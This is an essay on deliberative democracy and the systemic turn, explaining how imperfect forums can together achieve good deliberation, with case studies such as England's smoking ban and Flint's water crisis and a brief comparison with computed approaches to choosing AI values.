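# Deliberative systems as a nonideal model of reflection, compared with computing AI values by one procedure

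## Ideal deliberation and the problem of scale

Deliberative democracy is a theory of what makes political decisions legitimate, and a family of practices that developed around it. A legitimate decision is one that people have reason to accept even when they disagree with it. Supporters of deliberative democracy hold that a fair vote is not enough to make a decision legitimate, and that free and equal citizens must also be able to justify it to one another. They do so by deliberating, which means exchanging and weighing reasons to reach a practical judgment. Theorists contrast this view with aggregative democracy, in which a decision gets its authority from counting people's existing preferences. In practice, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deliberative Democracy*, established democracies usually need both deliberation and aggregation, and discussion before a vote is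 useful even when it ends in disagreement, because it clarifies what the vote is about.

Deliberation is much older than its connection with democracy. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (Gutmann and Thompson, 2004) traces it to ancient Athens. Aristotle argued that ordinary citizens debating together could decide better than experts acting alone, though he still preferred aristocracy. Edmund Burke called Parliament a deliberative assembly to defend it against popular opinion, and John Stuart Mill wanted the better educated to lead the discussion. Writers such as John Dewey first treated wide public discussion as a necessary part of democracy in the early twentieth century. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) did more than anyone to revive the idea in its present form.

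In *The Forum, The System, and the Polity* (2017), the political theorist Dryzek cites the philosopher Joshua Cohen's well-known formula that outcomes are legitimate if and only if equals could freely agree on them for reasons. On one reading of "could", nobody has to hold the discussion, and a wise enough official might reach a legitimate result by working out alone what equals would agree to. Gutmann and Thompson's account rules this out because it requires deliberation to happen in public rather than in one's mind. They contrast this with Rousseau, whose citizens reflect separately and then come to the assembly to vote. They also require that citizens be able to understand the reasons, and that the conclusion bind everyone for the time being but stay open to challenge. They want it kept open because human understanding is imperfect, so today's decision may look worse in the light of later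 evidence, and because the losing side will accept a decision more readily if it has a chance of reversing it.

Lafont (2006), in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, argues that someone who values deliberation only for its results has no principled objection to leaving decisions to an elite of moral and political experts instead of the public, if the experts turn out to decide better. Lafont therefore requires decisions to be mutually justifiable. The people who have to comply with a decision must be able to see that it is correct and see the reasons that support it, so neither a correct outcome nor bare agreement is enough.

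### The standards and what kind of ideal they form

Six standards recur in most accounts of good deliberation: inclusion, equality, reason-giving, mutual respect, openness to changing one's mind, and the absence of coercion. Habermas made several of them precise in what he called the ideal speech situation, whose rules Hammond (2025) sets out in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*. Everyone able to speak and act may take part. Everyone may question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, may stop anyone from using these rights.

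Bächtiger and colleagues trace how theorists have since revised some of these standards. Inclusion has changed little, and still means that people with interests at stake should have a voice. Most theorists now take equality to mean an equal opportunity to influence the result. It once seemed to mean equal influence, but that would give a bad argument as much weight as a good one. The newer standard is still demanding. Jack Knight and James Johnson argue that meeting it in full would require equal resources, including wealth and education. Reason-giving now covers any relevant consideration, including testimony and storytelling as well as formal argument, which matters most for people with little schooling in debate.

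Mutual respect means trying to see the world from the speaker's side. Black feminist theorists cautioned that nobody can do this completely, especially across a large difference in background. Openness means being willing to be persuaded by good arguments, which party politicians find the hardest standard to meet. Coercion includes threats and force, and participants can never remove it entirely, because power shapes even the words available to them ("mankind" was once the obvious word for humanity). Early writers also made consensus the goal, but most have given that up and now consider a discussion successful if it shows people clearly where they differ.

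No actual discussion meets all of these standards, and deliberative democrats do not expect one to. They treat the standards as regulative ideals, Immanuel Kant's term for standards that we can never reach but use to judge and improve ourselves. Being out of reach does not count against an ideal. Equal power, the ideal behind voting, is out of reach too, because even in a referendum, whoever words the question has more power than the typical voter. Hammond warns that scholars mistake the purpose of Habermas's ideal speech situation when they grade parliaments and citizens' panels against it. Habermas thought of it as something people have to presuppose when they argue, not as a design for meetings.

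A different distinction, between ideal and nonideal theory, became standard through John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Ideal theory works out which principles should govern a society, assuming that people comply with them and that circumstances are favourable. Nonideal theory works out what to do when some people don't comply or circumstances are unfavourable. Moving closer to the ideal is not always an improvement, because if one condition of the best arrangement fails, satisfying the others may make matters worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best. Publicity is a plausible example. Open debate looks right in principle, but legislators who depend on re-election tend to perform for an audience, and research that Bächtiger and colleagues review found more respect for opposing views in committees that met behind closed doors. The revision of the equality standard was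 a different kind of change, because theorists corrected the ideal itself rather than making a concession to circumstances.

### Why a country cannot hold one meeting

A small group can come fairly close to the standards of ideal deliberation. Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, imagines people on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble and decide to form a human chain. They may disagree about whether to tie themselves together or put the tallest person in front, but each can hear and answer all the others, and they can decide in time to act. Even if they fail to agree, trying helps by showing them which considerations everyone accepts as relevant.

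Gutmann and Thompson's opening case is a national decision, the American invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration argued for the war in public from October 2002 until the invasion in March 2003. The United States had more than 200 million adults. If 200 million of them had each spoken for one minute in a single meeting, the speeches would have lasted about 380 years without a break, with no time for replies. The months available had room for roughly 250,000 speeches, or one adult in 800. Even ten-second speeches would have taken more than sixty years. Better technology could let everyone talk at once, but it would not help them listen, and most of the standards depend on listening. A jury of twelve contains 66 pairs of people who might answer each other, while 200 million people form about 20 quadrillion pairs.

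Instead, the argument was scattered over many forums, or places where people deliberate. Critics answered the administration in Congress and at the United Nations. Gutmann and Thompson do not think it went well. Each side suspected the other's motives, and citizens could not check the secret intelligence behind part of the administration's case. But the government had put its reasons on record, so critics could return to them after the invasion, when the claims about weapons of mass destruction did not hold up. The public caught some of the error in this later argument, though too late to stop the war.

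The problem of scale would not have surprised earlier political thinkers. Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes defined democracy as rule by an assembly of all the citizens, and Pettit thinks they chose that definition to make democracy look unworkable. Almost every progressive writer between 1600 and 1800 rejected democracy in that sense, with Rousseau the main exception.

The usual solution is for a few people to deliberate on behalf of the rest, and Dryzek lists several ways to do this. Voters can elect a legislature. Organisers can draw a mini-public, a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study a question and make recommendations. Mediators can bring together partisans from each side, and a constitutional court can rely on its judges' expertise. All of these make the group small enough to deliberate by excluding nearly everyone, which weakens the claim that citizens have justified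 the decision to one another.

### The steps to 2012

Habermas's answer to this problem is the two-track model, set out in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992; English translation 1996). On one track, people form opinions in the informal public sphere, which includes the press, associations, social movements and ordinary conversation. On the other, parliaments and similar bodies turn opinion into binding decisions. Owen and Smith (2015), in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*, stress that the model relies heavily on transmission, the passage of reasons and proposals from one part of the system to another, above all to those who decide. The informal public need not reach any decision, but it has to notice problems early and press them on the institutions, as feminists and environmentalists did. The whole citizenry therefore doesn't have to assemble, but much depends on whether parliaments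 take up the problems the public has noticed.

In what scholars call the empirical turn, many later researchers studied how good the deliberation was in single forums, and they learned a lot about institutional design. Jürg Steiner and colleagues, whose work Bächtiger and colleagues summarise, scored parliamentary speeches on a measure derived from Habermas. They found better deliberation in consensual systems without strict party discipline, such as Switzerland's, than in adversarial ones. In a Finnish experiment, Kim Strandberg and colleagues formed groups made up only of people hostile to immigrants. Groups that simply talked became more extreme, while members of groups with a facilitator and deliberative rules became less hostile on average. This is fairly strong evidence that the outcome of a discussion depends on its rules as well as on the opinions people bring to it.

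The same research made it harder to believe that deliberative democracy could be located in any one forum. Claudia Landwehr and Katharina Holzinger compared two German debates on embryonic stem cell research. Members of the Bundestag mostly read out prepared statements and did not respond to each other, while participants in a citizens' conference came much closer to having a conversation. But Dryzek also reports a Swiss comparison on immigration, in which legislators justified their positions far more fully than citizens in an online forum did, though the citizens showed more respect for opposing views. Studies of one forum at a time could reveal such differences but not whether one forum's strengths ever made up for another's weaknesses, since few researchers had looked at what passed between forums.

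The American political scientist Jane Mansbridge had already broadened what counts as deliberation in a 1999 essay, "Everyday Talk in the Deliberative System". She held that friends and colleagues who argue over how people should treat each other are also working towards a practical judgment, even if no government ever acts on it. New terms such as "male chauvinist" and "homophobia" spread through exchanges between activists and non-activists, and changed behaviour that laws did not reach. GovLoop's *Book Club Week 5*, a summary of the essay for practitioners, illustrates this with an engineering department debating how it recruits students. The head of department insists that few women enter because few are qualified. The facilitator has asked everyone to avoid labels, and the meeting is stuck. Over coffee, a younger colleague angrily tells him to get over his male chauvinism. He thinks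 it over and changes his vote when the meeting resumes.

Her remark was bad deliberation by the facilitator's rules, but it did what the orderly session had failed to do. Mansbridge concluded that the standards should apply more loosely to everyday talk. People sometimes need a place to say a thing badly before they can say it in public, and those with little power may need anger to be heard at all. As Owen and Smith quote her, good deliberation does not require that every interaction show respect, consistency and open-mindedness, but "that the system reflect those goods". This changes the theory considerably, because a rude or one-sided exchange can now count in a system's favour, and the theory needs a way to tell when it does. Mansbridge and seven co-authors took up that task in an essay for Parkinson and Mansbridge's *Deliberative Systems* (2012), where they treated a country's many partly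 interdependent forums as a single system to judge.

Deciding which values powerful AI systems should act on raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Someone has to make the decision, and most people expect their values to improve with thought, so they have reason not to fix today's opinions permanently. But eight billion people cannot hold one meeting any more than 200 million can. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), hopes for a long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, debates its values before taking any irreversible step. Others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky in his 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, would have a machine do much of the thinking. Computed reflection means working out by calculation or simulation what people would value after ideal or improved thinking. It avoids the problem of scale because nobody has to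 meet. Enacted reflection is the reflection people carry out through their institutions over time.

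## What a deliberative system is and how it is judged

Mansbridge wrote the 2012 essay, the first chapter of Parkinson and Mansbridge's book, with James Bohman, Simone Chambers, Thomas Christiano, Archon Fung, John Parkinson, Dennis Thompson and Mark Warren. They came from different traditions within deliberative democracy and wanted to bring together the earlier accounts of a deliberative system. Owen and Smith call the essay the manifesto of the systemic turn. Its central claim is that no single forum, however well designed, has enough deliberative capacity to make most of a democracy's decisions legitimate. Deliberative capacity means the ability to do what deliberation requires, such as collecting the relevant reasons and hearing the people affected.

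Mansbridge and colleagues open with this claim and do not set out a formal argument for it, but one can reconstruct the argument from the standards they use:

1. A decision is legitimate, in the deliberative sense, only if people have weighed the relevant reasons, respected one another, and given those subject to the decision a fair chance to be heard.
2. Most decisions in a modern democracy affect very many people and depend on knowledge that no small group has.
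3. The features that make a forum good at one part of this work make it worse at another. Twelve people in a room can answer each other but leave out everyone else. An election campaign takes in nearly everyone but allows little exchange, and a panel of scientists has no mandate to choose the public's aims.
4. So no single forum can satisfy the first premise for most decisions.
5. Forums influence one another, and one may supply what another lacks.
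6. So anyone who wants to know whether a decision is legitimate has to look at how the forums work together.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a generalisation about institutions and has exceptions. A village of eighty people, for example, might settle the route of a footpath in one good meeting, so the claim covers most decisions, not all. The argument also doesn't show that any actual collection of forums succeeds where a single forum fails, since forums with the same blind spot will not correct it in each other.

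### The definition and the four arenas

England's ban on smoking in pubs illustrates what the definition covers. In 2005 the Labour Party promised a partial ban that would exempt private clubs and pubs that did not serve food. The government's own Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, objected publicly. A committee of MPs took evidence and reported that the exemptions were unfair to the people who worked in those pubs and clubs. The government then let its MPs vote as they liked, and in February 2006 the House of Commons chose a full ban by 384 votes to 184.

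Mansbridge and colleagues define a system as a set of "distinguishable, differentiated, but to some degree interdependent parts" that together form a complex whole. Differentiation means that the parts differ, as Donaldson's office, the committee and the Commons did in their members and jobs. Integration means that the parts connect, as they did when the committee questioned Donaldson and MPs read its report. The division of labour goes further than differentiation, because it requires some parts to do work that others would do badly. Six hundred MPs cannot cross-examine a doctor, and a committee of eleven has no authority to bind the country. Interdependence means that a change in one part changes some of the others, but not necessarily all of them, since nobody expects every local newspaper to affect every court.

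A system is deliberative if it handles political conflict and shared problems through talk. Mansbridge and colleagues count arguing, demonstrating, expressing and persuading as talk, which includes much more than formal argument. They set a separate standard for a good deliberative system, in which persuasion that raises relevant considerations replaces suppression, oppression and thoughtless neglect. A country can therefore have a deliberative system that works badly.

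They divide the talk into four arenas according to how it relates to the decisions of the state:

- The binding decisions themselves, in law and in the way officials carry it out. For smoking this includes the 2006 vote and the inspectors who later visited pubs.
- Activities that directly prepare those decisions, such as the committee's hearings.
- Informal talk about those decisions, including newspaper columns and arguments among the drinkers.
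- Formal or informal talk about matters of common concern that nobody intends the state to decide. Families had to work out whether a guest could smoke in the living room, and no law told them the answer.

The last arena keeps the everyday talk that Mansbridge discussed in her 1999 essay inside the system, but it also makes the system's boundary hard to find. Mansbridge and colleagues allow an analyst to draw the boundary around a set of institutions or around an issue. Owen and Smith object that neither method makes clear how far a deliberative system extends or how it interacts with, say, the economy or the family. Where the boundary is drawn can change how a system is judged. If an analyst leaves the tobacco companies' advertising out of the smoking debate, the debate will look healthier than it was.

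### Three functions that can conflict

Mansbridge and colleagues (2012) describe three functions of a deliberative system. The epistemic function is to produce opinions and decisions based on facts, logic and real consideration of the relevant reasons. The ethical function is to promote mutual respect among citizens. They treat respect as part of deliberation itself, because deliberating with people means seeing them as sources of their own reasons and claims. The democratic function is to include people in the political process on equal terms. A system that performs all three functions gives its decisions a better claim to legitimacy.

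Dean, Rinne and Geissel (2019), in *Systematizing Democratic Systems Approaches*, point out that these functions differ in kind. The ethical and democratic functions express norms about how people should treat each other, while the epistemic function concerns the quality of what the system produces. They also find little explanation in the literature for why theorists choose one list of functions over another. A long tradition going back to Mill values democracy partly because taking part in it educates people, yet the usual lists describe the system and omit its effects on the individuals in it.

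A part of a deliberative system can serve one function and harm another. Legislators who changed their minds in every good discussion would be deliberating well, but voters would have trouble knowing what they had voted for. Bächtiger and Beste argue in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non) Deliberative Politicians* that deliberation may be critical for sound policy or mutual agreement and still get in the way of responsiveness and accountability. They therefore ask where in a system deliberation is most needed, rather than assuming that more is always better.

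Mansbridge and colleagues examine the problem in the cases of experts, protest and the media. Handing a question to experts tends to help the epistemic function, but it can damage the democratic one if the experts choose the public's aims as well as the means. In the smoking debate, doctors were the right people to estimate how many bar workers would fall ill, but they had no special authority on whether a worker's health should outweigh a drinker's freedom. These two kinds of question are not fully separate, because somebody also has to choose which harms to measure, and that choice depends on both science and values.

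People without professional titles can also have relevant knowledge. In much of rural Nepal, women collect a large share of the firewood and fodder, but men long dominated the committees that ran community forests. The economist Bina Agarwal, whom Mansbridge and colleagues cite, found that forests recovered better where more women sat on those committees. In that case, including more women served both the epistemic and democratic functions.

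Protest raises the opposite difficulty, because a crowd that blocks a road puts pressure on people and may give them no reasons. Mansbridge and colleagues consider protests by the radical left and by the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that began in 2009, and describe them as disruptive and only weakly civil. Such protests might still improve the system if they voice a minority opinion that the public has long ignored, or if they bring better information into the debate. An analyst would have to compare the inequalities that the protesters reduce with their chilling effect on other people's deliberation, in both the short and the long run. This comparison is sensible but very hard to make, because the analyst would have to measure what people refrained from saying.

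The media connect the other parts of the system, because most citizens learn what happened in a committee or a court only from the news. Partisan outlets may do some good. They draw people into politics, which serves inclusion, and they have a motive to expose their rivals' mistakes. But these corrections reach the people who believe the mistakes only if the outlets' audiences overlap. A partisan outlet can also damage mutual respect even when its facts are right.

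### Judging the whole and the parts

Mansbridge and colleagues conclude from such cases that we should judge the system as a whole as well as each part independently. If we looked only at the parts, we would condemn the protest for its rudeness and miss what it added. But looking only at the whole can excuse almost anything, because it is possible to find some contribution even in an insult. Mansbridge and colleagues call this second mistake the blind spot of "old style functionalism", after the habit in earlier sociology of explaining every institution by the good it does for society. They ask for criteria that could show when undeliberative behaviour really does improve the system. Owen and Smith doubt that the three functions are precise enough to serve as those criteria.

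By the same rule, a mini-public that scores well on every standard can still leave the system worse off if officials use it to replace a social movement or party organisation that was doing useful work. Mansbridge and colleagues call this displacement. For example, a government might consult a mini-public instead of a trade union to avoid the union's objections.

Measurements of single forums are evidence for only one of the two judgements. *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* compares parliamentary debates in Switzerland, the United States, Germany and Britain with Europolis, a 2009 gathering of randomly selected citizens from across the European Union. In the parliamentary debates 23.6 per cent of contributions showed no respect, against 4.2 per cent in Europolis. Explicit respect differed much less, at 11.7 against 15.9 per cent. Judged as separate forums, the parliaments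 did worse. But members of Europolis had no government to hold to account, and part of an opposition's job is to be hard on the people in power. We cannot tell from these figures whether the lack of respect in parliament did more good than harm, because they record how people spoke and not what effect their speeches had elsewhere in the system.

### Coupling and five ways a system can fail

Coupling is how strongly a change in one part of a system changes the others. Mansbridge and colleagues think it should be loose, so that each part takes in reasons and proposals from elsewhere and adjusts to them, but stays independent enough to reject them. The defects they list are coupling that is too tight or too weak, two forms of domination, and entrenched partisanship.

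When coupling is too tight, the system loses its ability to correct itself. For example, on 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported, largely on the word of American officials, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. That morning Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television. Viewers could easily have thought that two independent sources agreed, but much of the newspaper's information had come from Cheney's own government. Investigators later concluded that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. A second forum protects against error only if it would notice something the first missed, and here the press was too close to the administration to do so.

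Decoupling is the reverse, where good reasons in one part of the system never reach the others. In 2006 and 2007 a citizens' assembly of 103 randomly selected people, one from each electoral district, spent eight months studying how Ontario elects its legislature and recommended a more proportional system. In the referendum that followed, 63 per cent of voters rejected it. Polls shortly before the vote had found that many people knew little or nothing about the proposal. Some voters would surely have rejected it anyway, but those who never heard the assembly's reasons could not have considered them. Democratic Audit's *coupling the relationships between different democratic institutions and practices needs champions* (2016) reports research in which formally connecting mini-publics to a parliament was not enough to make the coupling work, even though elected officials mostly welcomed a structured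 way to hear from citizens whom no organised group represents.

In institutional domination, one institution or its leader controls the others. A one-party state is the extreme case. Silvio Berlusconi, whom Mansbridge and colleagues mention in discussing these defects, came closer to it than most elected leaders. He owned Italy's largest private television company, and as prime minister he had influence over the public broadcaster. In April 2002 he publicly accused three of its presenters of misusing their programmes, and all three soon disappeared from its schedules. Italian viewers still had several channels, so counting the forums would not have revealed the problem.

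Social domination occurs when one social group or interest has excessive influence over many parts of the system, often because it has more money. Dean and colleagues describe how special interest groups draft model laws that American legislators adopt as if they were their own work. The same group might also pay for research, advertise in the press and fund election campaigns, so that opinions that seem independent come from a single source. The group can keep its advantage after the vote. In *Deliberating downstream*, John Boswell points out that inequalities of power also affect how a decision is carried out, when most of the public has stopped watching.

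The last defect is entrenched partisanship, in which people are so divided by ideology, religion, ethnicity or something else that they will not listen to the other side. In August 2009 the American politician Sarah Palin claimed that Barack Obama's health reform would set up "death panels" to decide who deserved care. Fact-checkers refuted the claim within days. In a Pew survey later that month, nearly half of the Republicans who had heard the claim thought it was true, compared with about a fifth of the Democrats. Unlike in the Ontario case, the correction was widely available, but many people had no reason to trust whoever offered it.

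These defects need different remedies, and the remedy for one can make another worse. Stronger links between forums are the obvious remedy for decoupling, but if one institution already dominates, they give it more ways to control the rest. One therefore has to ask both how tightly two parts are coupled and whether influence runs in both directions, so that a citizens' panel or a newspaper can correct a government as well as hear from it.

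### Dryzek's seven components

Dryzek's account starts with the parts of a deliberative system and puts less emphasis on its functions. The fullest version, which he developed with Hayley Stevenson, has seven components. These include the private sphere, where everyday talk happens, and public space and empowered space, which correspond roughly to Habermas's two tracks. People form opinions in public space and make binding decisions in empowered space. Transmission links public space to empowered space, and accountability makes the people in empowered space answer to the public for what they did.

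The remaining components concern the system as a whole. Meta-deliberation is deliberation about how the system is arranged, such as whether judges should be able to overrule parliament. Dryzek concedes that deep and widespread debate of this kind is rare and usually comes with a constitutional crisis. Decisiveness is the system's power to determine outcomes in competition with other political forces. A town council may deliberate well over its budget but have little decisiveness if a national ministry sets the figures.

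Dryzek's scheme applies more widely than a list of state institutions because it does not tie empowered space to a national government. He can use it for international climate negotiations as readily as for a city. However, the scheme loses some detail. Dean and colleagues note that empowered space groups parliaments with constitutional courts, although the two contribute to democracy in quite different ways.

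Dryzek judges a deliberative system by whether it is authentic, inclusive and consequential. Authentic deliberation makes people reflect without coercing them, connects their claims to more general principles, and involves give and take. An inclusive system covers the range of interests and discourses (roughly, shared ways of seeing an issue) present in the setting. Without inclusion, Dryzek says, there may be deliberation but not deliberative democracy. In a consequential system, deliberation affects what happens. The first two requirements overlap with the functions that Mansbridge and colleagues list. Those functions leave the third mostly implicit, since people could in principle become well informed, respectful and equal participants in a debate that changed nothing.

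Dryzek also gives the whole system more weight relative to its parts. His best-known example is Pauline Hanson, an Australian populist who won a seat in parliament in 1996 and was willing to use racial stereotypes. He argued that Hanson's rhetoric nevertheless left Australia more deliberative in one respect, because it made views that people had taken for granted or pushed to the margins clear enough for others to engage with. In such cases, Dryzek gives priority to the test of the whole system. Under the 2012 rule, an analyst would have to record the stereotyping as a fault, whatever good came of it. Stevenson and Dryzek have since moved some way towards that rule, and warn against being too quick to find benefits in undeliberative behaviour.

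The think tank Involve's *Room for a View* used the seven components to assess the United Kingdom and judged the health of its democracy fragile. All seven represented alternative views poorly, the connections between them were weak, and conditions were worsening overall. In the report's view, this left the country more open to populism and to domination by a few special interests. The assessment is broad and depends a lot on judgement, but it shows one advantage of the map, which directs attention to the links as well as the institutions.

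### A free press and a parliament that ignores it

Suppose a country's newspapers print whatever they like and its parliament ignores them. The definition of a deliberative system doesn't immediately settle whether the two form one. They differ from each other, and there is plenty of talk about political problems, but they seem to lack interdependence. Yet Mansbridge and colleagues list such decoupling among the defects of a deliberative system, and a system must exist before it can have a defect. If the parts have no influence on each other at all, the definition implies that they do not form a system.

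Interdependence comes in degrees and can be indirect, which resolves the difficulty. A newspaper that legislators never read may still persuade voters to remove them, or prompt someone to go to court. If even one such route is open, the country has a deliberative system with a serious defect. If every route is closed, because the elections are a sham and the judges obey orders, the free press belongs to a deliberative system that does not influence the state's decisions. That system might still change how people treat their neighbours, as talk in the fourth arena does. In Dryzek's terms, the country has public space and empowered space but lacks transmission, and perhaps accountability too, and its deliberation about law is not consequential.

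Something close to this happened in Flint, Michigan. The city began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014, when it was run by an emergency manager whom the governor had appointed and local voters could not remove. Residents complained about the water's colour and smell, and reporters covered the complaints. In October General Motors stopped using the water at an engine plant because it corroded the parts. The elected city council voted 7 to 1 in March 2015 to go back to the old supply, but the emergency manager dismissed the vote as incomprehensible. The water was leaching lead from the pipes, and officials agreed to switch back only that autumn, after university engineers had published tests of the tap water and a local paediatrician had shown that lead levels in children's blood had risen.

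Residents had been giving the warning from the start, but it got through only about eighteen months later, when outside experts repeated it in a form that officials found harder to dismiss. Nobody had planned for the information to arrive that way. Flint had a deliberative system in the minimal sense, and it eventually corrected the error. But it was a bad system by any of the standards above, and the delay harmed children who had no part in the argument.

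Loose coupling requires legislators to consider the reasons that reach them, but leaves them free to reject those reasons. A legislature that gave in to every press campaign would be too tightly coupled to the press and would repeat the press's mistakes. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a parliament considered an argument and rejected it or simply ignored it. The best evidence that it considered the argument is a public reply that addresses it, because critics can then check the reply and come back with a better objection.

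## How imperfect forums can add up to good deliberation

The case for a deliberative system rests on the premise that a forum good at one part of deliberation is usually worse at another. Dennis Thompson, one of Mansbridge's co-authors in 2012, had earlier reviewed the evidence for this in an article translated into Spanish as *Teoría democrática deliberativa y ciencia política empírica* (2019). Trained facilitators improve a discussion and help people learn from it, but they can also make participation less equal. Diana Mutz found that Americans who talk politics with people they disagree with become more tolerant of their opponents but less likely to take part in politics. People feel less urgency about defeating opponents who seem reasonable to them.

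The four national parliaments that showed less respect than Europolis gave better arguments, with a sophisticated or in-depth justification in 38.7 per cent of contributions, against 10.1 per cent in Europolis. But this trade-off is only a tendency. A case that *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* presents as best practice scored higher than both the parliaments and Europolis on both measures, with sophisticated or in-depth justification in 53.2 per cent of contributions and explicit respect in 26 per cent. The sample is small, at 158 contributions, but the case shows that one forum can sometimes do well at both.

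### Goodin's sequence

The political theorist Robert Goodin (2005), in *Sequencing Deliberative Moments*, contrasts two models of deliberation. In the unitary model, one person or group shows all the virtues all the time. In distributed deliberation, different people play different roles and the virtues appear one after another, which Goodin suggests might be "good enough". The sequence has four stages, all taken from ordinary party politics. Imagine a party that is considering a tax on petrol:

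1. In the caucus room, members of the party meet in private. This stage supplies candour, because a member can admit that the tax would hurt rural drivers without giving the other parties a quotation to use.
2. Parliamentary debate supplies reasoned argument. The party now has to defend the tax in public against people who are looking for its weakest point.
3. The election campaign supplies attention to the common good. A party that wants votes in both towns and villages cannot defend the tax only by what its own supporters would gain.
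4. Bargaining after the election supplies an acceptable compromise. If no party has a majority, several of them might agree on the tax with a rebate for rural drivers.

No stage would count as good deliberation on its own. The caucus leaves out the opposition, and few people change their minds in the debate. As Owen and Smith explain, Goodin also requires the stages to come in the right order or combination and to affect each other for the better. If a member admits the problem with rural drivers after the party has published its manifesto, the admission comes too late to shape it.

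Goodin called this arrangement "deliberative Schumpeterianism", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 described democracy as a competition between leaders for people's votes. Schumpeter had a low opinion of what voters could work out for themselves. Goodin likewise leaves nearly all the talking to politicians, but he finds most of the virtues of deliberation in what they do. The campaign is probably the weakest stage, since a party can also win by promising one group benefits at another's expense.

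### Parkinson's four stages

In *Deliberating in the Real World* (2006), John Parkinson follows a decision through four stages: define, discuss, decide and implement. Different stages give different roles to activist networks, experts, the bureaucracy, the media, mini-publics, elected assemblies and direct votes such as referendums. England's smoking ban fits the scheme well.

Defining the problem calls for openness to concerns that officials have missed. Doctors and campaigners raised one when they presented smoke in pubs as a danger to staff as well as a nuisance to customers. Discussion should test the claims carefully, as the committee of MPs did by questioning witnesses. The decision needs authority and accountability, which the Commons had because voters could remove its members. Implementation needs practical knowledge and even-handedness. For example, officials had to settle when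 a smoking shelter counts as indoors, and they decided it does if its walls are less than half open.

Parkinson adds a last stage, implementation, to Goodin's sequence, which stops at the bargain. A law leaves discretion to the people who carry it out, and *Deliberating downstream* describes how better-resourced groups use this "wriggle room" to avoid costly obligations. They can thereby undo what good deliberation achieved earlier. Implementation can also reveal a problem that nobody foresaw, and the sequence then starts again with someone defining the new problem.

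Parkinson also departs from Goodin by including citizens' own reasoning in the sequence, for example by letting mini-publics take part in the discussion. Parkinson thought it would be a "strange deliberative system indeed" if none of its parts met the standards of deliberative democracy. Owen and Smith consider Goodin's sequence such a system.

### Who puts the parts together

Thompson doubts that the functions in Goodin's model will stay separate. Arguing and bargaining are hard to tell apart in practice, since a negotiator who says "my members will never accept that" may be both giving a reason and making a threat. It is also unclear whether they should be separated, because a bargain that nobody has to justify may only reflect who was stronger. Thompson also questions how the institutions would be coordinated. Even if each one reliably supplied its own virtue, somebody or something would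 still have to combine the results, and none of Goodin's four stages does this.

A jury trial solves this problem on a small scale. Dryzek points out that nobody expects the lawyers to weigh both sides fairly, because the jury does that. This works because the lawyers have to persuade the people who give the verdict. Dominique Leydet, whose work Dryzek discusses, notes that the mass public cannot decide particular issues in this way, so legislators can ignore the other side's arguments. In August 2013, however, the British government asked the House of Commons to approve military action in Syria without being sure of its own party's votes. Ministers therefore had to answer the objections, and they lost by 285 votes to 272. Leydet would encourage such dissent within parties. Dryzek would go further and replace upper houses with chambers of randomly selected citizens, who would reflect on the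 legislators' arguments but not make laws.

Thompson sees promise in iterated deliberation, in which a proposal goes back and forth between institutions and each round can correct the one before. For example, in the early 1990s Oregon ranked medical treatments to decide which ones its public insurance would cover. The first list, based on a cost-effectiveness formula, placed dental caps just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. After heavy criticism, the commission consulted citizens' groups and other institutions, revised the list substantially and sent it to the legislature. Thompson finds many flaws in the process but thinks the final list was better than the earlier ones. The process did not require assigning a separate virtue to each institution in advance, though someone still had to decide when to stop revising.

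Any such arrangement also depends on how well arguments pass from one forum to the next. *Politics in Translation* (Neblo and White 2018) sets out four conditions for this. People in the receiving forum have to know what the other forum has produced (awareness), be able to put it into their own terms without distorting it (translatability), take it seriously (receptivity), and be able to act on it (flexibility).

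Translation is often the hardest of these. Suppose parents tell a city that a road junction is dangerous, and the traffic department finds no accidents there in its records. There may have been none because the parents no longer let their children cross there. Neblo and White compare such losses to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. They see no perfect remedy, because simple messages travel more easily than specific ones but are also easier to distort. Practice helps, and so does redundancy, meaning several forums that do similar work. If each of the four conditions holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, an argument gets through only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴).

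### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A city wants to build a flood wall, and the one serious objection is that the wall would push water into a neighbouring district. The city could leave the plan to one strong forum, an expert commission with the power to change it, which misses this kind of objection 10 per cent of the time. Or it could rely on three weaker forums (a residents' meeting, a local newspaper and a council committee), each of which misses the objection 40 per cent of the time. Either arrangement fails if the objection never reaches the decision-makers. The example assumes for now that they act on a sound objection whoever brings it.

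| Arrangement | Arithmetic | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One strong forum, which also decides | 0.10 | 10% |
| Three weaker forums with independent errors, and every finding arrives | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 6.4% |
| The same three, but each finding arrives 70% of the time | (1 − 0.6 × 0.7)³ = 0.58³ | 19.5% |
| Every finding arrives, but in 20% of cases all three share a blind spot | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ | 21.25% |

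In the second row, the three weaker forums together beat the commission because the objection is lost only if all three miss it. In the third row, each forum must both find the objection and get it through. It does so 42 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.7) and fails the other 58 per cent. The three forums match the commission only if each finding gets through about 89 per cent of the time.

This comparison favours the commission, because it makes the decision itself and has nobody to convince. If it could only advise, and its advice also got through 70 per cent of the time, it would fail in 37 per cent of cases (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), nearly twice as often as the three weaker forums. Many expert bodies and mini-publics can only advise, so this is often the fairer comparison.

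In the last row, all three forums miss the objection in a fifth of cases, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty flood map. In the remaining cases, each misses it 25 per cent of the time. Each forum's overall error rate is still 40 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), so a researcher who tested the forums one at a time would see no difference from the second row. To see the difference, the researcher would have to check how often the forums fail together. A shared blind spot in just over 5 per cent of cases would cancel the advantage over the commission.

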